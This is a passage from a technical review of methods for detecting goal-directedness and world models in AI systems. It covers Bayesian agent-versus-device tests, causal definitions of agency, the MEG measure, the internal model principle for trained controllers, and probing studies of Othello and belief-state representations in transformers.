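The other procedures owe much to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett distinguished the *physical stance*, which predicts a system's behaviour from its physical make-up, from the *intentional stance*, which treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this choice of stance into a calculation. The input is a record of what the system observed, $x$, and what it did, $y$. One set of hypotheses describes *devices*, which follow rules from inputs to outputs, and another describes *agents*, which choose actions that serve some goal. With equal prior odds,

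$$P(\text{agent} \mid x,y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

where $M_g$ and $M_d$ are the average probabilities that the agent and device hypotheses give to the recorded actions, weighted by how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand.

One method compares two explanations of a system's behaviour: that it is a device, or that it is an agent with a goal. It was tested on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, its next move depends on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. If it is an agent, it heads for one of the balloons and makes mistakes at some unknown rate. Suppose the triangle takes ten steps, and each is the only best move towards the red balloon. The hypothesis that it is an agent heading for the red balloon gives this path a probability of 1/11, averaged over all error rates. Moving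 at random in four directions would produce the same path about one time in a million.

The results below are negative log probabilities, so the lower number in each row marks the better explanation.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
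| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path favours the agent hypothesis by about 940 to 1. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device score was lower than the agent score (64.5 against 92.1), so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that sometimes change their goals, the agent score fell to 30.3, and the triangle looked like an agent.

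Orseau and colleagues follow Dennett in treating the thermostat as a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The rock would be classified as a device, since "stay where the first wave left you" predicts its position perfectly. They also discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which can play well just by reacting to the board. "It wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description of the network than a list of its weights. Most trained networks that do well at a task would probably look like agents for the same reason.

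The comparison has a technical weakness when the device hypotheses include every computer program. One such program calculates what an agent with a given goal would do, so describing an agent as a device takes at most the length of that program plus the length of the goal's description. The evidence for agency is therefore limited, however long the record is. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises computing time.

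### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They object that a method based only on what a system actually does may mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happens to fit a pipe and blocks the flow as well as a valve would. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent under their definition.

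Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but ice makes it slip the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If an investigator usually puts the cheese on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it should start going left. It should also switch if the ice starts sending it the wrong way three-quarters of the time.

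The procedure takes many such experiments as input. The investigator lists the variables (the mouse's choice, its final square and whether it gets the cheese) and treats the rule behind each one as changeable too. The investigator then changes one rule at a time to see whether the rule behind the mouse's choice changes in response. To separate ends from means, the investigator breaks the link between the mouse's square and the cheese. The mouse stops adapting to the ice, so it cared about its square only as a way to get cheese. The procedure produces a diagram that labels decisions and goals and assigns them to agents. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct if, among other conditions, agents always respond optimally and the investigator can impose any rule on any variable.

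If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat keeps working as before and makes the room colder and colder, so by this definition it isn't an agent. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished policy. The rock on the beach isn't an agent either, because it would settle in the same place however its position affected the sea.

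This is awkward for a test that is supposed to find goals inside a finished network. It also leaves a borderline case, where a recurrent network with fixed weights detects during a drive that its steering has reversed and compensates. An investigator who compares whole drives would see one unchanged policy that covers both situations, while one who compares the minutes before and after the reversal would see the policy adapt.

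### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is high when the assumption that a system pursues a goal predicts its actions much better than chance does. Let $U$ be the utility that expresses the goal. For a single decision $D$ with $n$ possible actions, made after observing $s$, they compare the system's policy $\pi$ with a family of model policies:

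$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d',s]}}, \qquad \mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

$\beta$ sets how reliably the model policy picks the better action. When $\beta$ is zero, the policy chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is infinite, it always picks the best action. Each model policy is as random as it can be for the utility it achieves, so the model assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and competence. The log probability of several decisions is the sum of their individual log probabilities.

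Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, each equally often, and gains 1 for reaching it and loses 1 otherwise. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model has $\beta = \log 2$ and does the same. The score is $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 + \log 2 \approx 0.19$.

| Mouse | MEG for cheese |
|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Goes towards it 80% of the time | 0.19 |
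| Chooses at random | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 |

The mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help predict what it does. The last row reflects MacDermott and colleagues' choice to allow negative $\beta$. They allow it because consistently avoiding cheese is no more likely to be an accident than consistently finding it, and they note that a minus sign could distinguish the two.

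A thermostat that always chooses correctly between on and off scores 0.69 per decision for keeping the room near its target. With the rewired heater it still scores 0.69, because it chooses wrongly every time. The rock can't affect the waves, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot influence. But if the investigator treats the rock's position as its decision, and includes both that position and the first wave in the target, the rock also scores 0.69. The investigator only has to assign high utility to the rock lying on the beach after a high wave and on the seabed after a low one. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions.

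They also applied the measure to an agent in a grid of 40 squares, which had to reach a goal region while wind sometimes pushed it towards a cliff. When they widened the goal region from one square to four, the optimal agent's score for the true goal fell, because more policies would have done well by luck. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted its behaviour better.

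Poor performance can also come from a lack of ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tom Everitt and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with a measure that takes an agent's relevant abilities into account. If an agent's separately measured skills would let it finish 80% of its tasks and it finishes 60%, lack of skill doesn't explain the gap. The paper also cites a 2025 proof by Bellot and colleagues that differences between an agent's world model and the real environment strictly limit what anyone can infer about its goals from behaviour. The paper's own method adds probes of a language model's activations to tests of the model's behaviour in a grid world.

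A system can also influence the world without having a goal. *From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026) defines *agency gain* as the extra accuracy a predictor gains from knowing a system's actions. The thermostat would score above zero because knowing whether the heater is on helps forecast the temperature. The rock would score zero because it does nothing. But a heater that switches on and off at random would also score above zero, even though it has no goal.

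### Reading goals into a system

Under Simon McGregor's 2017 definition, a system is an *as-if agent* if its effects on its surroundings are roughly the decisions that some formal theory of rationality would recommend, given assumed beliefs and goals. The definition leaves aside whether the system really is an agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) develops this idea for a simple theory in which a rational system maximises its chance of succeeding at least once. The method takes a full description of how the system would respond to any sequence of observations and returns every combination of an imagined environment and a success condition for which those responses are optimal.

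For the thermostat, the output includes the obvious reading, in which the heater warms the room and success means reaching the set temperature. It also includes a reading in which the thermostat believes that any departure from its switching rule will permanently end its chance of success. Every deterministic system has a reading of this second kind, which makes its actual behaviour the only optimal one. The rock, for example, can be read as believing that it must stay exactly where it is.

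McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognise agents by their behaviour. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) give the proofs in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, and specifically question whether agents and devices can be told apart in the way Orseau and colleagues propose. I don't think the theorem defeats that proposal.

A goal such as "do exactly this or fail forever" takes as long to describe as the behaviour itself, so a prior that favours short descriptions gives it no advantage over the matching device. But the theorem shows that the verdict then depends entirely on the prior. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework gives no way to tell which readings are better or more natural.

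Their work also shows how closely attributed beliefs depend on attributed goals. Suppose a system's first step either succeeds and leads to place X, with probability 0.9, or fails and leads to place Y. The system can't tell the two places apart, and to succeed again it must take action A in X or action B in Y. If it only needs to succeed once, it should choose B, because A helps only when it has already succeeded. An observer who infers its beliefs from its actions would say it was sure of being in Y, although it is in X nine times out of ten.

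*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) also examines the system's internal states. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent sees only clues about a hidden state and tries to maximise its total reward. The test takes a machine's rules for updating its state and choosing outputs, a proposed POMDP, and a map from machine states to beliefs about the hidden state. The machine passes if the beliefs assigned to it change by Bayes' rule and each output is optimal for the current belief.

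In the worked example, the machine's state is a number $m$ between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that the hidden state is 1. The machine takes action 1 if $m$ is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. From $m = 0.4$, its update rule gives a new state of about 0.64 after one sensor reading and about 0.116 after the other. Bayes' rule gives the same two numbers, and only the second leads to action 1. The action rule is optimal only if the payoffs are costs, although the paper labels them rewards. If the sign of the payoffs is reversed, the same beliefs and actions no longer fit the proposed goal.

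This test never refers to the real environment, unlike the theorem by Virgo and colleagues about systems that stay within a good set. A thermostat in a drawer therefore has the same possible interpretations as one on a wall. Under one interpretation, "on" means certainty that the room needs heat, and heating is rewarded when it does. A rock qualifies trivially, because a machine that always gives the same output solves any problem with only one available action.

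### How much depends on the observer?

Every procedure needs choices from the investigator, and the verdicts vary with them.

| Method | Chosen by the investigator | Thermostat | Rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled-variable test | Candidate quantities, disturbances | Controls the temperature at its sensor | Controls neither candidate |
| Agent or device | Hypotheses and their prior weights | Borderline | Device |
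| Causal definition | Variables, whether design counts | Agent only with its design process | Not an agent |
| MEG | Decisions and target variables | 0.69 per decision | 0 or 0.69 |
| As-if agency | Theory of rationality | Many goals fit | Many goals fit |
| POMDP reading | Decision problem, map to beliefs | Passes | Passes trivially |

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Its main argument is that the same behaviour may fit many goals, described more or less finely. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food, or the cheese now rather than later. Whatever conditions define a goal, adding one more gives a different goal that may also fit the behaviour. The mouse may even be searching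 for something yellow without registering that it is cheese, in which case part of what makes cheese its goal lies outside the mouse.

Experiments can separate many of these descriptions. Replacing the cheese with a yellow sponge tests whether the goal is food or something yellow, just as the lamp separated the temperature at the thermostat's sensor from the temperature in the rest of the house. No finite set of experiments rules out every alternative, so the answer is always relative to the distinctions that someone has tested. Still, two investigators who apply the same disturbance to the same quantity should find the same missing effect, just as two people who choose the same frame of reference have to agree on a car's speed. The objection is stronger against methods that need a prior over all possible goals, because observation alone doesn't determine the prior.

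Rajcic and Søgaard also worry that MEG would count a mouse as goal-directed when it has no influence over its goal, for instance because there is no cheese. Random and optimal behaviour are then indistinguishable, so MEG gives zero, which seems right when behaviour provides no evidence.

The problem is harder when two mice compete for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of decisions. The causal definition allows for several agents. Kenton and colleagues apply it to a learning system in which one part chooses actions and another predicts their reward. They find two agents when they describe the system in fine detail and one when they describe it coarsely. Both descriptions are accurate, which supports Rajcic and Søgaard's point that the number of agents depends on the chosen variables.

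They argue that looking inside the system doesn't remove the difficulty, because different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to identify each network's task from its raw weights. It did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that the weights lacked that information. Reordering a network's hidden units changes the list of weights without changing what the network computes, so raw weights are a poor input for such a classifier. Running each network on examples from both tasks would test more directly which one it had learned.

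Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how behaviour develops in realistic simulations instead of trying to detect goals. They also accept that goal measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. Simulations are a sensible way to look for harmful behaviour, but researchers still have to choose the scenarios and the quantities to record.

### A prediction about mechanism

MacDermott and colleagues note that a MEG score applies only to the situations measured, so a goal that merely correlates with the real one can score well there and fail elsewhere. They suggest that understanding a network's internal algorithm might reveal the relevant variables and give answers that hold in new situations. Behavioural methods give no reason to expect any particular structure inside the network.

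The internal model principle can be used to predict part of a network's internal structure from its behavior. Suppose the controlled-variable test shows that a network keeps some quantity on target despite sine-wave disturbances of frequency 2, whatever their size and timing, and that the network receives only the error. In the linear case, the principle predicts that the controller contains an oscillator with eigenvalues $\pm 2i$, and that the oscillator's input vanishes when the quantity is on target. None of the other methods makes a prediction this specific. MEG, for example, gives the same score to any two controllers that behave identically in the measured situations, even if their internal structures differ.

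The prediction also partly answers the argument about different mechanisms. Two linear networks can spread the same oscillator over different units and have weights that look unrelated, but both have the oscillator's eigenvalues. An investigator can therefore look for a property that all the mechanisms covered by the theorem share.

The internal model principle doesn't specify which quantity to test, and its prediction fails for controllers that don't meet its assumptions. If an investigator finds strong control but no oscillator, the network may be measuring the disturbance directly, which the investigator can check by hiding the disturbance from the network. Otherwise, the network may be relying on strong feedback or on a model in the plant.

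## Do networks trained as controllers learn the dynamics of what disturbs them?

Testing the principle's prediction requires training a network in a loop with a plant, disturbing the plant with signals from a known family that the network can't measure, and comparing the network's own dynamics with the law that generates the signals. No published experiment seems to have done all of this. Several studies come close by reading hidden quantities out of trained controllers. But the principle requires a network that can continue the signal, and a network from which a probe can read a disturbance's present value may only be storing recent measurements, like the memory that stored the last three digits of a rotating string.

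### Learning in a closed loop

Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, trained 100-unit recurrent networks to push a mass to a target position and hold it there. At each step the network receives the mass's position, but not its velocity, and outputs a force. They compared this closed-loop training with open-loop training, in which an identical network learns to copy a trained network's outputs and its own outputs do not affect what it receives next.

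In the closed loop, the network learned in three stages. It first learned to push against the mass's displacement, as proportional control does, which is unstable for this plant. For example, if the force is −0.04 times the position, the mass swings back and forth, and after 50 steps (the length of a training episode) the swings are about 2.7 times as large as at the start. In the second stage, the error hardly improved for a while as the recurrent connections changed until the force also depended on velocity. The network had to work out the velocity from changes in position. Adding a force of −0.3 times the velocity to the example above makes the swings shrink by 14% per step. In the third stage, with the loop now stable, further training made the movement faster and removed the oscillation.

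The open-loop network ended with a similar policy, but partway through training its control of the mass got much worse before recovering. Over all of training, its copying error fell about tenfold and its control error about ten-thousandfold, so a small improvement in copying can make a large difference to control. The lane-keeping network of Quan and colleagues also learned by copying, which is one reason their separate proof of stability matters.

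Ger and Barak call the second stage "building a world model". This is a model of the plant. Nothing outside disturbs the mass, so the internal model principle doesn't require the network to model anything else.

In their other task, which is closer to the theorem, a network moves a cursor to follow a target. The target's path combines four sine waves with frequencies from 0.1 to 0.4 cycles per second, and their timing is randomized in every episode. The network learned the frequencies one at a time, slowest first, and the eigenvalues of its recurrent weights changed at each stage. While learning the second frequency, it temporarily got worse at the first.

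A linear exosystem generates the target, and the network in this task was linear too. If the network received only the error, perfect tracking would require its recurrent weights to have eigenvalues of about 0.98 ± 0.63i for the slowest wave and 0.69 ± 2.49i for the fastest. Ger and Barak don't make this comparison, and the theorem wouldn't guarantee a match, because the network receives the target's position as well as the cursor's. The force that keeps a unit mass on a path equals the path's acceleration, and a network can estimate that acceleration from the last few target positions without being able to generate the path. Hiding the target for a few seconds would help show whether the network can generate the path, since only a network that can would keep the cursor on it for long.

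Training can give a network the eigenvalues it needs. Ger and Barak, reproducing earlier work by Bordelon and colleagues, trained a linear network to copy the response of an oscillating filter, and a pair of the network's eigenvalues converged on the filter's. But that network was trained against the correct output at every step, whereas a controller has to learn what works from its effects on the plant.

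### Estimates of the plant's state

The usual account is that a recurrent controller stores a *belief state*, the probability distribution over the plant's hidden state given the controller's past observations and actions. Åström showed in 1965 that a controller can perform as well using this distribution as using the full history.

*Observer-Feedback-Feedforward Controller Structures in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Mattson and Wigren, 2023) reports a similar result for networks trained to control a randomly generated linear plant with ten state variables and noisy measurements. One network had a separate recurrent part, with a state of ten numbers, meant to estimate the plant's state. Another had 64 recurrent units and no imposed structure. In both, weighted sums of the network's state closely matched the plant's true state, so the estimate didn't depend on building in a separate estimator.

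Zhang and colleagues then added a disturbance to a different plant, a pair of water tanks, by making the upper tank leak through an outlet of varying size. The networks measured the size of the outlet, so they did not have to model how it changed. When Zhang and colleagues replaced this measurement with zero, control became much worse. Even the best controller could no longer counteract rapid changes in the leak, because it had relied on the measurement, like the heater controller that measured the sunshine.

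Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven argue in *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) that a controller needs only the part of the belief that determines its best action. This part is the *value gradient*, which describes how the best achievable future cost changes with each variable of the plant. In a linear plant with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, the value gradient is a fixed matrix times the estimated state, so the two accounts agree.

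In a test of this idea, networks had to bring a simulated, rhythmically firing neuron to rest using only noisy voltage readings. Across six recurrent architectures trained on reward alone, linear readouts explained 81% to 96% of the variation in the neuron's state and 73% to 91% of the variation in the value gradient. Knowing the state perfectly would let a linear readout explain about 87% of the variation in the gradient, and only one architecture clearly exceeded this. Most of the networks therefore look more like state estimators.

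Leeftink and colleagues then added a training objective that pushed the hidden state towards the value gradient. This made the gradient easier to read in nearly every architecture, and it improved walking in two simulated humanoid robots. Because the objective changed the training, these results don't show how the original networks used their hidden states. If their account is right, though, a network might represent a disturbance only through the action it requires. Someone looking for an internal model should then look for the required input as well as the disturbance, as in the nonlinear regulator equations.

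### Robots that infer their own physics

Robot engineers often vary friction, mass and other properties from one simulated episode to the next, a method called *dynamics randomisation*. An early example is *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), in which a robot controlled by a recurrent network pushed a puck to a target. The real robot succeeded 89% of the time, and 91% after the experimenters attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck. A network trained with a single value of puck friction succeeded 48% of the time. These results measure only behaviour, so they don't show how the network adapted.

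In *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020), researchers trained decoders to read physical parameters from the recurrent state of networks controlling a walking robot, some trained with randomisation and some without. For most parameters, randomisation made no difference to how well the decoder worked. It clearly helped only with the front-to-back position of the pelvis's centre of mass, where it reduced the average error from 2.99 to 1.77 millimetres. A network's memory summarises recent movement, and movement depends on the robot's physics, so a decoder can often recover a parameter even when training gave the network no particular reason to estimate it.

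The same caution applies to newer results. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a separate controller for each of 1,000 simulated quadrotors (drones with four rotors), then trained one small recurrent network to imitate them all. In new flights with these drones, a linear probe of the network's 16 hidden units explained about 95% of the variation in thrust-to-weight ratio, and its estimate improved during the flight. When someone rested a tool on top of a real drone, the network adapted and the drone didn't stay below its target height.

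That looks like integral action, because the tool's weight is a constant disturbance. But the probe read the value of a fixed parameter, which the network could have kept re-estimating from new measurements instead of storing. Eschmann and colleagues found signs that the network depends heavily on velocity readings. When they delayed the readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds in simulation, the drones began to bob up and down.

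The network also receives its own previous motor commands. A controller that outputs its last command minus a multiple of the error is an integrator even if it has no hidden state, because the last command stores the running total. A search of only the hidden units could miss such an integrator. The highest thrust-to-weight ratio in training was 5, and the network left a large height error on a simulated drone with a ratio of 12. An ideal integrator in a stable loop would remove any steady part of that error, so the network may have learned an estimate that works mainly within its training range.

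Other claims about implicit estimation have weaker support. *Non-Prehensile Aerial Manipulation using Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a recurrent network can infer friction because its memory summarises past states and actions, but this shows only that such an estimate is possible. *SleepWalking* (2026) examines which features of the terrain and the robot's body can be recovered from the memory of a robot that walks without vision. But the robot's training includes reconstructing such features, so recovering them wouldn't show that learning to walk is enough for the memory to encode them.

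### Integrators that engineers add

Engineers would have little reason to add integrators if training reliably produced them. Training may fail to do so partly because of the reward. If the penalty is the square of the error, an error of 0.01 adds a penalty of only 0.0001, so removing it barely improves the reward. *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards* (2024) describes the lasting errors that such rewards can leave and a way to reduce them by adding an integral term.

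Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, put the integrator after the network instead. They gave the network an extra set of outputs, accumulated these over time and added the totals to its direct outputs. For each of two simulated electrical systems, they trained 550 networks with the integrator and 550 without. In a power grid with constant loads, the best network with the integrator had an average penalty of 0.0273, compared with 0.0528 for the best network without it and 0.0276 for a conventional controller with an integrator. Adding the integrator also made training harder, and in the other system, an electric motor, the median network did slightly better without it. None of these networks was recurrent, so the comparison doesn't show that a recurrent network would fail to learn an integrator.

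The grid's voltage alternates 60 times a second, so a controller would normally need an oscillator. Weber and colleagues describe the voltage in coordinates that rotate at the same rate, which turns the sine wave into a constant. An integrator combined with this change of coordinates can then replace the oscillator. The integrator and the coordinate change are both outside the network, so someone who examined only the network would find no model of the wave.

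A network can also have an integrator and fail to use it properly. In *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021), a controller for a small aircraft learned in simulation to use integral action against disturbances, but in real flight it settled consistently off target. Even an integrator without decay did not fully remove this error. Such an integrator's total keeps growing while an error lasts, so the network's output must at some point have stopped responding enough to the total. The engineers eventually corrected the error by estimating it and adding the estimate to the target.

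*Physical AI* (2026) explains that when an actuator is already at full power, an integrator keeps accumulating error that it can't correct, which later causes a large overshoot. Engineers therefore limit the accumulated total or let some of it decay. A trained network might learn similar limits, so an investigator would have to look for the integrator over the range where the network uses it.

Learned controllers can reach zero steady error when their training reward penalises the running total of the error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2025) compared four learning algorithms with a classical controller that has an integrator. On a simulated chemical reactor and on two masses joined by a spring, all five had a steady error of 0.00 when there was no disturbance. The training reward included this penalty, so the result doesn't show that the networks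 would have learned integral action without it.

Their measurements also show that a controller can reach zero error and still be far from robust. In the two-mass task, the classical controller would stay stable if the loop's gain increased about elevenfold, while the learned controllers could tolerate an increase of only 18% to 39%, depending on the algorithm.

### Closest to a law of motion

*Modular Transfer Learning with Transition Mismatch Compensation for Excessive Disturbance Rejection* (2020) uses one network to supply the disturbance's present and future values and another to choose actions from those values and the plant's state. To do its job well, the first network must capture something of how the disturbance changes over time. The design requires this, however, so it isn't evidence that such a model emerges from learning to control.

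*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) found that the hidden states of trained networks settled into repeating cycles that nobody had designed. These cycles attracted nearby states and appeared in tasks from mazes to video games, with several architectures and training methods. Further tests are needed to tell whether they are internal models. An agent that repeats its movements receives repeating observations, which could drive the hidden state through a cycle even if the network couldn't generate one alone. An attracting cycle also pulls nearby swings back to a single size, whereas the oscillator that regulated the room could sustain a swing of any size.

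| Work | What the researchers identified | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ger and Barak | Changes in the network's eigenvalues, not matched to the target's law | Tested one target frequency at a time |
| Zhang and colleagues | Present state of the plant | Set the disturbance measurement to zero |
| Leeftink and colleagues | Present state and value gradient of the plant | Training objective |
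| *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* | Values of fixed physical parameters | Whether physics varied in training |
| Eschmann and colleagues | Value of a fixed physical parameter | Weight on the drone, delay in velocity readings |
| *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* | Cycles in the hidden state, not matched to a disturbance | Task instances |

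The studies of added integrators did not decode a disturbance's value or its law from inside a network. Each intervention in the table changed the training, the task, the plant or the network's inputs. None altered an estimate inside a trained controller to test whether the plant would respond as if the disturbance had changed.

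## Do game-playing and language networks use the world models found in them?

Researchers who study board games and text prediction, unlike those who studied trained controllers, often alter the estimates inside their networks. Their experiments can show that a probe can decode a fact about the world from a network's activations, that changing those activations changes the network's behaviour as if the fact had changed, or that the network uses them to work out where different actions would lead and choose between the results. These findings are easy to confuse, but the first two do not establish the third. For example, if a satnav read its instructions from a stored list, an investigator could find the car's position in its memory and change the next instruction by changing that position, even though the satnav would not be comparing routes.

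### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Players flip the opponent's discs by trapping a line of them between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only a list of the squares played so far, without the rules or a view of the board, and had to predict a legal next move.

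After training, the network's top choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and its top choice was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained nonlinear probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. At the best layer the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 25% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, they took a partly played game, chose one square, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They repeated this at each later layer, because later layers also draw on activations that still encode the original board. They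 then took as many of the network's top predictions as the altered board had legal moves, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

Judged by the altered board, the adjustment reduced the average number of errors in the predictions from 2.68 to 0.12. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards are better evidence because the network can't have learned the right answers for them from its training games.

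Linear probes had failed in this study, with error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been trained on the wrong variable, the colour of each disc. The network represents whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, which determines the legal moves. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for black and white. Adding one of these directions to the activations was enough to flip a disc, with 0.10 errors on average. A search for a representation of a disturbance inside a controller could also fail because it tests for the wrong variable.

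Nanda and colleagues also found that the network can predict moves in other ways than by using its representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board representation in late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors. An intervention can therefore show that a network responds to a representation without showing that the network's usual output depends entirely on that representation.

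Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned similar features of the board. Predicting legal moves does not require looking ahead, because a move's legality depends only on the present board. Training on random games also does not reward a network for favouring positions that lead to a win.

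### Prediction without a target

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied prediction in a simpler setting, where they could calculate what an ideal predictor should believe. They generated sequences from *hidden Markov models*, sources that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. One of their examples repeats a three-symbol pattern of a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who starts watching partway through has to work out which of the three comes next.

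| Digits seen | Chance that the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random digit is next | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the digit after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The three beliefs give the same prediction for the next digit but not for the one after it. A network that only had to predict one digit could therefore treat them as the same, but it needs to distinguish them if it has to keep predicting as more digits arrive.

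Shai and colleagues trained transformers only to predict the next symbol from a source. When the source has three hidden states, each belief about its current state is a point in a triangle, and the points an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. A linear map from the 64 activations at the last layer reproduced this fractal, and the pattern disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs. Another source emits two random digits followed by a third that depends on them. An ideal observer of this source can hold 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give identical next-digit predictions. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$), but not distances between next-digit predictions (0.31). This network's representation of the beliefs was spread over several layers, so a probe of the last layer alone would have missed it.

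These transformers contain a model of their source, but they cannot influence the source and have nothing to regulate. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls such models passive predictive models, and distinguishes them from action-conditioned models, which predict how the environment responds to an agent's actions. The transformers are the natural control for any test of goals, because a test that finds a goal in a network that only predicts is wrong. They also weaken the Bayesian inference that a network containing a model regulates something, since internal models like theirs are probably common among good predictors.

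The training procedure reduced the prediction error by adjusting the network's weights, so the network's accuracy does not show that it has the goal of predicting accurately. The finished network does nothing to make the source easier to predict, and if its predictions get worse, its weights do not change to correct them.

A predictor is also harder to exclude than the rock or the clocks. If someone feeds its predictions back in as input, it can continue a sequence after the source has stopped, and altering its beliefs changes its output. It would then seem to pass the practical test that the rock and the clocks failed, unless the plant must be something other than the network's own output.

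Current language models behave similarly without special training. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models, including Qwen3.5-9B, sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of these sources, which are therefore unlikely to have been in the language models' training data. The predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes could then decode the correct belief with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. When Balcells and colleagues altered the part of the activations that carried the belief, the predictions stayed about as good if the new belief was appropriate, and became much worse if it was unrelated.

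The predictions were less impressive than the probe results. On four representative sources, Qwen3.5-9B did about as well as a predictor that uses only the last 4 to 11 letters. Balcells and colleagues found that intermediate layers usually contained enough information to make better predictions than the model's final ones. A probe can therefore overestimate how much of a belief the model uses in its output.

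### Maps that don't fit together

A network can also make accurate predictions with an inconsistent world model. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) cites a 2024 warning by Keyon Vafa and colleagues that networks can pass the standard tests for world models and still have an incoherent internal state. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks almost always proposed a legal next turn. But two routes that end at the same corner should allow exactly the same continuations, and the networks often allowed different ones. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' outputs contained impossible streets, and the networks handled detours badly.

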